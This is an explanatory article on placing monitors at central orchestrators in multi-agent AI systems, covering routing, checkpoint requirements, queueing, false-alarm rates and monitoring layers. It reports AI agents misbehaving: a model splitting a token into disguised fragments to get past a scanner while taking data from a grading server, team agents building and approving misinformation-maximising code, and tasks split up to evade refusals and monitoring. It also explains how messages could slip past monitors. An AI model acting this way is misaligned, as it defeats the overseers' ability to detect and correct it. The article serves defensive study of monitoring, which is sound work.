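# Central Orchestrators as Monitoring Points in Multi-Agent AI Systems

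## What orchestrators, workers and monitors are

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect what the others know or do. In one common design, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task into parts, gives each part to another agent, called a worker, and combines their results. If the workers write only to the orchestrator, everything the agents tell one another passes through it. A monitor is a model, program or person that examines agents' messages or actions for signs of harm. A monitor placed at the orchestrator could in principle read all the messages, keep a copy and step in when something looks wrong. Whether this works in practice depends on what agents write down, where the text goes, and what agents can do without writing to anyone.

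### Agents, orchestrators and workers

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but by itself it cannot open a file or send a payment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the model's text into an action and feeds the outcome back as text, and the model plans again. The scaffold supplies the tools, such as file access, a web browser or a terminal. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs, and the harness carries it out. Reading an agent's text is a plausible way to monitor it because the agent has to write down an action before it can affect anything outside itself.

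The model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls, and often the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Two copies of the same model with separate context windows count as two agents. Text that one agent has read enters the other's window only if something passes it on, such as a message or a file that both can open.

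*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four duties of an orchestrator: choosing a worker for each subtask, giving that worker the relevant part of the context, combining the outputs, and retrying or reassigning work when a worker fails. Engineers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke. All messages between agents pass through the hub, which may be the orchestrator itself or a router, which is ordinary software that forwards messages by fixed rules. In their paper on *InconLens*, a tool for debugging agent systems, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) contrast this centralized design with layered hierarchies, agents that negotiate directly as peers, and a common pool of messages that every agent can read.

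It is unclear how widely companies use these systems, despite how much has been written about them. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found few organisations that deliberately connected agents to each other. Coding was the main exception, since commercial coding tools already start workers to handle subtasks in parallel.

### A running example

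A hypothetical company uses one orchestrator and eight workers to update its payment software. The software pays every refund in dollars, and an engineer asks for customers who paid in euros to get their refunds in euros. Six workers each change one part of the software: the database, the refund calculation, the exchange-rate lookup, the connection to the bank, the customer's refund page and the accounting reports. The seventh worker writes and runs tests, and the eighth reviews the new code for security holes.

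| Step | What happens | Text produced |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer describes the change | A ticket of a few lines |
| Planning | The orchestrator works out which parts of the software the change affects | Chain of thought and a list of eight subtasks |
| Assignment | The orchestrator starts the workers | Eight prompts, each with a subtask and the file names and decisions that go with it |
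| Work | The workers read files, edit code and run commands | Chains of thought, tool calls, tool results, new code |
| Report | Each worker finishes its part | Eight final messages, such as "added a currency column to the refund table, all tests pass" |
| Correction | The orchestrator finds that two workers round cents differently and sends one of them back | A follow-up prompt and a second report |
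| Merge | The orchestrator combines the changes, runs the full set of tests and merges the result into the company's main code | Tool calls, test output, a description of the change |
| Answer | The orchestrator replies to the engineer | A summary |

Most of this text stays within a single agent, and only the assignments, reports and corrections pass between agents. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for an agent toolkit from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the same division. A worker normally starts with a fresh context window. It has its own standing instructions and may load project files, but the prompt is the only content the orchestrator passes to it. Its tool calls and their results stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator, so a worker can read dozens of files and return a paragraph. The toolkit saves the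 worker's full transcript in a separate file, but the orchestrator does not receive it.

The same toolkit has an optional tool that lets workers message each other. A worker with this tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session. The payment company leaves the tool out.

### Monitors, logs and audits

The company's monitor could be a simple program that searches messages for card numbers, or a language model that scores how suspicious each message looks, with a person checking the most suspicious ones. If the monitor is a model, the company needs to consider whether that model is reliable. A trusted monitor is a model that its developers have good reason to believe will not work against them. It is often weaker than the models it monitors. The term comes from AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems safe even if they have aims of their own.

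A monitor that reads messages as they arrive can hold one back, but some questions come up only later. Suppose that a month after the merge, customers complain that their refunds are a few cents short. The company then needs an audit, which examines the record after the event to establish what happened and which agent caused it. An audit requires a log, the stored record of messages and actions, and a way to find the entries that belong to the refund change across all nine agents. Those linked entries form a trace. Anthropic's toolkit helps link entries by marking every message from inside a worker with the identifier of the call that started the worker. For audits, Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs along with the relevant context, which is much more than the messages at the hub.

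### Why the group needs watching as a group

Testing each agent separately and using only those that pass may not prevent these problems. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Safety properties may fail to compose, as both proofs and experiments show.

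*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that agents can have a forbidden capability together that none of them has alone. For example, the accounting worker might be able to read stored card numbers but not send data outside the company, while the bank-connection worker can send data outside but not read card numbers. A test of either worker alone would correctly find that it cannot steal the numbers, but the two together can. The smallest case in the proof has this form, with two capabilities that unlock a forbidden third only in combination. The mathematics is intentionally simple. It shows that the danger is possible but does not estimate how often real agents would combine their abilities in this way.

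Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that safe components can form an unsafe system. They further show that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. With fixed limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but is computationally intractable in general. A perfect monitor is therefore unavailable even for a single agent, and the practical question is how much harm an imperfect one would catch.

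Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents' behaviour in an experiment close to the payment example. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks involved writing business proposals for situations in which US federal agencies had taken action against real companies. The other two were software tasks, for which the team had a manager that divided the work among coding agents. One of these was to build a news recommender that would maximise views, using a collection of articles in which the false ones tended to draw more readers.

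On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposals fitted the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of that lead came from single agents refusing the task, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Because a language model assigned these scores, the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38.

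The transcripts suggest that dividing the labour caused much of the harm. Each worker reasoned about its own piece, and constraints that the manager had not written into the assignment tended to be lost. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards against dubious articles, but teams almost never built such safeguards. Review by other agents helped little. In one run, a coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked for approval from a second agent, which approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

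It is unclear how far this generalises. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the proposals shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale. The gap nearly vanished on the second software task, which concerned hospital treatment, but stayed the same size on the news task. The GPT models in the study showed differences in only some scenarios. All of these models are well behind the current ones, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to a team built today. The uneven pattern matters more, because it means that a good result for a single agent does not guarantee a good result for a team.

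A central agent is also not a safeguard just because it is central. Shen and colleagues varied the layout across 90 teams and found that hub-and-spoke teams scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value. They were comparing layouts, though, and left monitor agents to future work.

Agents can fail as a group even when none of them attempts anything harmful and the same behavior from a single agent would be a nuisance at most. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

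Attackers can also hide a harmful task by dividing it among agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for separate Claude agents, which got it past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. He also suggests that agents may make each other behave worse, as when OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

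### The case for the hub

A monitor needs to see the combination if that is where the harm lies. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a survey of medical agents, gives the usual argument for central orchestration, that it "enables oversight and provides clear points of intervention". The survey also lists two drawbacks, a possible single point of failure and some delay. A hub also leaves fewer links to watch. Nine agents that may all write to each other form 36 pairs, but with the orchestrator as hub, the payment company has only eight links, all of which meet at the orchestrator. If the accounting worker tried to send card numbers to the bank-connection worker, the message would have to go past the monitor.

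This argument relies on four conditions:

1. **The agents coordinate only through messages.** The payment workers all edit the same body of code, so the company would have to know that they do not use it to pass information to each other.
2. **Every message passes the hub.** There must be no second route, whether the company built it on purpose or left it open by accident.
3. **A monitor at the hub can read and judge the messages.** It has to understand what eight workers report about payment code, tell a dangerous report from an ordinary one, and keep up with the pace.
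4. **Harm shows in the messages early enough to stop it.** If the first sign of a bad refund change is a worker's final report, the worker must not already have done the damage with its tools.

Each of the four could fail while the others hold, and the following sections test them separately. Unlike the others, the fourth can fail and still leave the company with a log that an auditor can use. This happens when harm shows in the messages too late for the monitor to prevent it. If the harm never shows in the messages, a log of the hub's traffic will not help the auditor.

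## Making every message pass through one point

To make every message pass through the hub, the company has to decide who can write to whom and then enforce that layout. Without enforcement, a worker could still use another route.

### Counting the links

If n workers can all write to each other, each has n − 1 possible partners. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of links is n(n − 1)/2. With a hub, each worker is linked only to the hub, so there are n links.

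| Workers | Links if all connect in pairs | Links with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

The earlier figure of 36 pairs for the payment company counted the orchestrator as a ninth agent.

A hub reduces the number of places where the company has to install and maintain a monitor, but it does not reduce the amount of text. If the database worker has to tell the accounting worker about a new column, the message travels once over a direct link but twice through a hub, from the first worker to the hub and from the hub to the second. If every pair among 100 workers exchanges one message, the hub handles all 4,950 messages and the network carries 9,900 transmissions.

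The monitor also needs to read the second hop if the hub can change the message. A router forwards the same text it received, so the monitor needs to read it only once. An orchestrator usually writes new text. It reads the database worker's report and then writes a prompt for the accounting worker, which may leave out half of the report. To detect the omission, the monitor has to compare both texts.

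### What a checkpoint has to guarantee

Computer security met a similar problem decades ago. Many programs share one computer, and something has to check each attempt to open a file. A 1972 study for the US Air Force, led by James P. Anderson, set out the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user or program to read or change something. It has to meet four requirements:

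- **Always invoked.** Every attempt triggers the check, including when the system is busy.
- **Impossible to bypass.** No other path leads to the same file.
- **Tamper-proof.** The programs under the check cannot alter it.
- **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test all of it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the principle that every access to every object must be checked for authority "complete mediation". They wrote that the checks must cover start-up, recovery and shutdown as well as normal running, and that the system must reliably identify who is making each request. They also advised suspicion of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. The same requirements apply to agents. A hub falls short of them if it checks only a worker's first message, or if it restarts a crashed worker without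 reconnecting the monitor.

The payment company could use the orchestrator itself as the checkpoint, or put a router between the agents and attach a separate monitor to it.

| Requirement | Language-model orchestrator | Router with a separate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every report reaches the model, but the model may not check each one | Code calls the monitor for every message |
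| Impossible to bypass | Depends on sandboxes, credentials and network rules | Depends on the same things |
| Tamper-proof | Workers' text enters the context from which the model decides what to do next | The router does not interpret the text, though the monitor does |
| Small enough to verify | No | Yes for the router, no for a monitor that is a language model |

The orchestrator is worst at resisting tampering. If a worker's report contains the sentence "the security review of this file is already complete", the orchestrator may skip the review. Anthropic's agent toolkit addresses a small part of this problem by scanning a worker's final message, before the orchestrator reads it, for text that imitates the harness's own control tags or the start of a new conversation turn. The toolkit escapes such text with a backslash and sometimes adds a warning line. It never removes or rewords what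 the worker wrote, so a misleading sentence in ordinary English still reaches the orchestrator.

A router can be a short program that holds every message until the monitor returns a score, and nothing written in a message can change that. The monitor still reads untrusted text, so a carefully written message might fool it. But the company can give the monitor no tools and accept only a score from it. A fooled monitor would then let a bad message through, whereas a fooled orchestrator could reassign the work.

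Fixed rules can do more if the messages have a fixed form. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which an agent fills in named fields instead of writing a paragraph. In their example, an agent that books travel receives a form with the departure airport and cabin class left blank, so it stops and asks for them. Given a plain-text request, it would have guessed and booked a business-class seat from the wrong city. They add that structured handoffs give an organisation a definite place to attach logging and evaluation. The payment company could require every final report to list the files changed, the commands run and the test results, and the router could reject a report with a missing field, although it could not check whether the list was true.

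Even the router meets the old standard only for a narrow claim. It can guarantee that the monitor receives every message sent through the hub, but not that the monitor judges those messages well. An operating system can look up in a table whether a program has permission to read a file, but no such table exists for whether a message about refund code is harmful.

### How current products route messages

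Several products from the leading developers follow the hub pattern. In the toolkit that the payment company uses, workers return only a final message. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts workers in parallel, waits for all of them and returns one combined response. By default, its workers cannot start workers of their own.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a hosted service in which an orchestrator can hand out work in two ways. It can delegate to workers directly, one level deep and with at most 25 workers open at a time, and send them follow-up messages. It can also write a workflow, a program that runs many agents in phases and passes results from one to the next while the orchestrator does something else. As with a router, ordinary code moves the messages, but the orchestrator writes the rules, so people outside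 the team may not have examined them before the run.

In other designs, no single agent handles every message. One of OpenAI's developer interfaces lets a root agent start workers that start further workers, with no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of agents. For example, an agent called "reviewer" can have its own worker called "tester", and the two can write to each other without the root agent composing or forwarding anything. OpenAI's software delivers these messages, so they still pass through a hub, but OpenAI's customer does not run it.

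The customer can then read only what the vendor passes on. In another hosted service from OpenAI, a live stream of events shows when one agent creates, messages or interrupts another. The events can omit the content of the message, and OpenAI warns that the stream is not a full transcript. Customers can inspect each worker's history later in saved records, so a monitor that relied only on the stream could miss text that an auditor would later find.

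Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose purpose is to let agents message each other directly. Each team has a lead, but any member can write to any other by name, and the software adds each message to a file that serves as the recipient's mailbox. If the team also has a shared task list, members can pick the next free task without asking the lead.

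This feature shows that a monitor can read every message even when no orchestrator relays them. In auto mode, a setting that spares the user most permission prompts, a classifier reviews each message before delivery and can stop it from reaching the recipient. The agents talk as peers, and the delivery software serves as the checkpoint. Monitoring depends more on passing all messages through the same code than through the same agent.

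The feature is off by default, but a company that turns it on may get more peer messaging than it planned. If the lead gives a worker a name in an interactive session, that worker becomes a team member, so a team can form when nobody asked for one. The software also gives the messaging tool to members that run inside the lead's process, even if the company's definitions of those workers forbid it.

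Claude Code also lets one session send messages to the same user's other sessions without going through a lead. Where the feature is available, it needs no setup. The model can send a message on its own, for example to warn another session about a change that affects that session's work. An engineer with two sessions open on the payment code may therefore have a second route between them.

### What enforces the route

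Some rules in these products hold whatever the model decides, while others are prompt instructions that the model usually follows. Anthropic makes this distinction when it discusses how to stop a model from starting too many workers. It says an instruction "only steers Claude", so developers should also set hard limits.

| Rule | What holds it in place |
|---|---|
| A worker cannot message other workers | The company leaves the messaging tool out of the worker's session |
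| Workers cannot start their own workers | Anthropic's hosted service rejects a configuration that would allow it |
| No more than five workers run at once | The toolkit refuses the call that would start a sixth |
| Other users of the same machine cannot message a session | The operating system restricts access to the session's inbox |
| A session inside a container cannot message one outside it | The container, a sealed-off environment for running programs |
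| The orchestrator waits for a person's approval before it starts a workflow | An instruction, which "nothing enforces" |
| A session does not ask another session for an action that its own user denied | An instruction, though the other session's permission checks still apply |

Leaving out the toolkit's messaging tool closes only that channel. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted services, all agents in a session share a file system, so one worker can leave a file for another to find. A later section covers this route.

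Credentials are another weak point. Anthropic's hosted service lets a company declare which outside services each listed worker can use, but the stored passwords and keys apply to every agent in the session. The orchestrator can also create unlisted workers, which get the orchestrator's own tools, so a company that wants separate limits has to switch this option off. In OpenAI's equivalent, workers inherit the connected tools along with their credentials. OpenAI's Codex gives more control by letting developers give a worker its own sandbox setting, such as permission to read files but not change them. But when the user changes permissions during a session, Codex applies the new choice to the workers it starts, even if their own files specify something else.

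To get close to complete mediation, the payment company would have to build more than these defaults provide. Each worker would need its own sandbox and its own credentials, which would give access only to the tools for its part of the job. A network rule would block every connection except those to the router and these tools. The bank-connection worker then couldn't reach the accounting worker directly, regardless of its prompt. This setup would be less convenient, because the workers could no longer edit the same copy of the code, and the company would need a way to transfer each change from one sandbox to the next.

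### How long messages wait

A hub that handles one message at a time makes the others wait. Queueing theory gives the average delay for a simple case in which messages arrive at random, λ per second on average, and the hub can handle μ per second on average, with handling times that also vary at random. The hub is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average number of messages in the hub, including the one it is handling, is ρ/(1 − ρ). A general result called Little's law says that this number equals the arrival rate times the average time T that a message spends there. Dividing by λ gives

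T = 1/(μ − λ)

A hub that can handle 10 messages a second needs only 0.1 seconds for each. The rest of the delay is waiting.

| Messages arriving per second | Average time in the hub |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 seconds |
| 9 | 1 second |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds |

Raising the load by 10%, from 9 to 9.9 messages a second, makes the delay ten times as long. At 10 or more messages a second, the queue keeps growing.

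Ordinary routing software is fast enough that this rarely matters, but a monitor that is itself a language model is much slower. Suppose it takes 2 seconds per message, so that μ is 0.5, and each of the eight workers sends a message every 20 seconds. Then λ is 0.4 and the average delay is 10 seconds. With two more workers, λ reaches 0.5 and the average delay grows without limit. Human review would take far longer.

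The company could run two copies of the monitor and send half of the messages to each, which would cut the delay to 3.3 seconds. Each copy would see only half of the conversation, so it could miss harm that lies in a combination of messages. The company could also deliver every message immediately and let the monitor read a copy afterwards. That would remove the delay, but the monitor could no longer hold a message back.

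The formula fits agents only roughly. If each of the eight workers waits for a reply before it writes again, the queue never holds more than eight messages, and the work slows down instead of the queue growing longer. But workers that start together often finish together, and these bursts of messages cause longer waits than the formula predicts.

### What centralising does to the work

The delay a central orchestrator adds matters little if it makes the team much better at its job, but measurements show that this benefit depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools and prompts and matched amounts of computation. Workers in the centralised teams exchanged messages only with an orchestrator, while agents in the decentralised teams could all message one another and debated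 until they reached a consensus. The table gives average success rates across models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse company finances | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench | Carry out common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
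| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft | Plan and craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The financial work is easy to divide. One worker can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The centralised team unnecessarily assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and used its budget on messages. Centralised teams also did worse than single agents on a sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They succeeded on 27.8% of the tasks, against 34.4% for single agents.

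The payment update most resembles the tasks in the software row, where the three arrangements have about the same results. That row covers only 20 tasks per setup, with a typical uncertainty of 20 percentage points either way, so its small differences mean little.

Most of the extra turns come from using a team, whether or not it is centralised. Centralised teams needed 285% more turns than a single agent, and decentralised teams needed 263% more, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A company that has already decided on a team therefore adds relatively few turns by centralising it. A company that could use one agent should compare the centralised team with that agent instead, because adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. The study used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind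 today's. If the threshold still holds, single agents using stronger models will now exceed it on many tasks where they previously fell short.

The study's centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task and sent 0.39 messages per turn, or about 11 messages per task. One such team would hardly burden a router, but messages could queue if hundreds of teams shared a slow monitor.

#### Errors that spread

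Kim and colleagues' best-known result concerns errors that pass from one agent to the next. They put error amplification at 4.4 times the single-agent level for centralised teams, 7.8 times for decentralised teams, and 17.2 times for teams whose members had no contact. There are three reasons to be careful with this result, although it looks like strong support for a hub.

Kim and colleagues estimated the figures from the text the agents produced, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many answers were wrong. Measured by failed tasks, they put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. When they used all their measurements together to predict a team's success, the error figure by itself added nothing statistically significant.

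The layout also cannot explain the difference. In the teams with the worst figure, every member sent its output only to one collecting point, so their links formed the same star as in the centralised teams. That collecting point just joined the outputs, while the orchestrators in the centralised teams cross-checked the workers' reasoning before combining it, and could go through several rounds. The benefit seems to come from the checking, and a router that only forwards messages would not provide it.

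Finally, these errors were honest mistakes, such as contradictions, miscalculations and forgotten context. An orchestrator that catches a wrong number in a financial analysis may still miss a worker that is trying to hide something. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, hub-and-spoke teams scored slightly lower on ethics than teams with other layouts, so a layout that helps catch mistakes can still fail to prevent misconduct.

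#### Choosing the orchestrator and the size of the team

For safety, the company might prefer an older and weaker model as orchestrator if it had better reason to trust that model. Kim and colleagues tested teams of strong and weak models on the web-browsing benchmark. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 0.42 and the all-strong team 0.32, but the mixed centralised teams of OpenAI and Google models scored lower than their all-strong counterparts. Using a weaker but more trusted orchestrator may therefore reduce performance only slightly for some models and considerably for others.

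Traffic through the hub grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns to the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. These figures are extrapolated from small teams, so the general shape is more reliable than the numbers. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams that build web applications. The number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again, while total use kept rising. The payment company's team is near that size, so the company has little reason to want a hub for 100 workers on a single task.

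### Where nobody can impose a hub

In the systems discussed so far, one company controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum rules that bind any two interacting agents. A monitor has less reach in each successive tier.

Under singular governance, one organisation has authority over every agent and the medium through which they communicate. The payment company is in this position, so it can decide which tools its workers have, put each worker in a separate sandbox and make a router their only connection. If it rents a hosted service, it keeps its authority over the system but has to work with the controls and records the vendor offers.

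Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules. The members may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace operator may set them. Suppose the payment company and its bank each use agents to settle disputed refunds. Neither can install a monitor in the other's system. They could agree to send all messages between them through a shared hub, but they would have to settle who runs it, who may read the log and who can block a message. Their interests may differ on these points, since the log could show which of them has to pay for a mistake. Each company's internal messages would probably stay behind its own hub, so nobody could read the whole conversation.

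Open environments have no central authority. Agents meet over the public internet, and any common standards are voluntary. Reid and colleagues describe distrust as the default here, with each organisation containing and verifying every interaction. A company can still route its own agents' incoming and outgoing messages through a gateway it controls, which amounts to a hub for its side of the conversation.

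The gateway would reveal little about an outside agent reached through A2A, a protocol for cooperation between agents with different owners. In Google's 2025 specification, one agent sends a request to the other's web address, and neither has to share its plans, its internal reasoning or how its tools work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller receives a description of the remote agent, an ID for the task and the states the task goes through. The remote agent may pass parts of the task to other agents, and the protocol gives the caller no right to see those messages.

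An organisation can leave the first tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that as soon as a customer uses an agent to deal with a system built for humans, that system includes an agent nobody in the company governs. If the payment company put an agent on its refund page, a customer could send an AI browser to argue for a refund. The company's hub would record what the browser wrote to the company's agent, but not the instructions the browser had received or any other agents it had consulted first.

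## How a monitor reads and scores the traffic

To judge whether a message matters, the monitor needs to know what the worker was asked to do. Suppose the payment company's accounting worker reports, "Exported last month's refunds and compared the totals." That is ordinary if the worker's job was to correct the totals. If its job was to change a column heading, someone should ask why it needed a month of customer data.

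### From message to score

The router can send the monitor the message, the names of the sender and recipient, the sender's assignment and some earlier messages. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI goes further and gives the model that reviews its agents the same context they had when they acted. That context is a fair basis for judging a decision, although any text that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewing model.

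The monitor then turns the package into a suspicion score. The simplest method is a fixed rule. For example, the last digit of a card number follows from the others by a known formula, so a program can search messages for long numbers that fit the formula. About one random number in ten also fits, so the rule produces some false alarms. Persuasive wording in a message can't prevent an alert, but a worker can evade the rule by spelling the digits out as words.

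A language model can apply a vaguer test. The company might tell it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a message is to help move customer data outside the company. Unlike the card-number rule, the model can compare the message with the assignment, but it is slower, costs more and is easier to fool.

Another method uses an activation probe, a small classifier that examines the numbers inside a model as it produces its output, instead of reading the text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes running such classifiers on every token the company's most capable models generate in training and testing with tools. Probes require access to a model's internals, so the payment company could not use them if it rented its models from a vendor.

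A language model's scores are often useful only for ranking messages, and a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. The company therefore has to find a useful threshold by measurement. It could run the monitor on a few weeks of old traffic that it believes to be harmless and count how many messages score above each level. If its staff can review 100 alerts a day and the agents send 100,000 messages a day, it should set the threshold so that one message in 1,000 scores higher. To find out how much harm that threshold would catch, the company has to plant harmful messages and count how many trigger alerts. The result applies to real attacks only to the extent that they resemble the planted messages.

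### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company now uses agents for all its software, and they send those 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones, so it catches 9 of the 10 but also flags about 1,000 harmless messages. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 daily alerts are correct. At five minutes each, the alerts take 84 hours to review, which would require more than ten people working full time.

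If p is the share of messages that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate dominates this formula.

| False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Share that are true | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 19 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

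Better detection barely changes the share of alerts that are true. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful messages but kept the 1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,010 alerts, 10 of them true. The company also cannot reach the lower false-alarm rates in the table at 90% detection just by raising the threshold, because a higher threshold usually lets more harmful messages through. Cutting false alarms to a tenth without losing detection takes a better monitor.

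The table also assumes that the company knows how common harm is. If only one message a day is harmful, the share of true alerts in the middle row falls from 8% to below 1%. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alerts for each true one may start to dismiss alerts by habit. If they do, the monitor and reviewers together will catch a smaller share of harmful messages than the monitor flags.

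### Cheap monitors first, expensive ones later

Running monitors in series can make a stronger one affordable, because it reads only the messages that a cheaper one flags. Suppose the first monitor flags 98% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 5,010 messages, which is too many for staff to review but manageable for a stronger model. If the stronger model flags 95% of the harmful messages it reads and 1% of the harmless ones, staff get about 59 alerts, 9 of them true, and need five hours to review them. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. The second monitor is probably more likely to flag a harmless message if the first one did, so the real gain would be smaller.

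OpenAI built its internal monitoring on this principle. The system has four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI both describe:

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code in isolation to test the evidence |
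| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network records and other system data, before the decision to alert a person |

OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms because later layers can discard them. In August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did.

A harmful message that the first layer passes never reaches the better monitors. To find out what its probes miss, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. This sample misses a single bad message 19 times out of 20, but it is more likely to include some of the misconduct when it takes many messages. The chance of including at least one of k messages is 1 − 0.95^k, which passes 50% at 14 messages and 90% at 45. With a 0.2% sample, a 50% chance would take about 350 messages.

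### One message, a moving window or the whole session

Scoring messages one at a time fails when each message is acceptable but the sequence is not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case involving a model that the company used internally and that works alone for very long periods. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the grading server. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the text contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and had its program join them at runtime, so the full token never appeared in the text.

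The scanner could not have caught this, but a monitor that read the whole sequence would have caught it easily. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model and, before restoring it, added a monitor that reads the entire session as it develops.

Reading more costs more. Take a session of 200 messages with 500 tokens each:

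| What the monitor reads after each new message | Total tokens read |
|---|---|
| The new message only | 100,000 |
| The last 10 messages | About 1 million |
| The whole session so far | About 10 million |

The last figure grows with the square of the session's length, so doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the reading. Software that stores a model's intermediate results can avoid much of the repeated work. The monitor can also read less often. For internal Codex traffic, which skips the probes, NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up room in its context window. Checking when the agent summarises makes sense because a summary can drop details that a later check would need. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

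The choice of unit also affects how often false alarms occur. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of single messages will flag something in about 87% of harmless 200-message sessions (1 − 0.99^200). If every flag paused the session, most long tasks would be interrupted. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, about 18% of these sessions would pause at least once.

Scoring each session once, instead of each message, would produce far fewer false alarms. The 100,000 daily messages make up 500 sessions, and if the 10 harmful messages fall in 10 different sessions, 2% of the sessions are harmful. With 90% detection and 1% false alarms per session, staff would get about 14 alerts, 9 of them true. A reviewer might need an hour per session instead of five minutes per message, but the total would still be about 14 hours instead of 84. However, a monitor probably would not keep the same error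 rates on text 200 times as long, and a score that arrives at the end of a session comes too late to stop anything in it.

A monitor that reads a moving window of messages can miss connections between messages that are far apart. If the window holds the last 10 messages, two halves of a token sent 11 messages apart never appear in it together. Even a full session covers only what one agent or conversation produced, so detecting harm divided among several workers requires a way to join their sessions.

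### Checking before or after delivery

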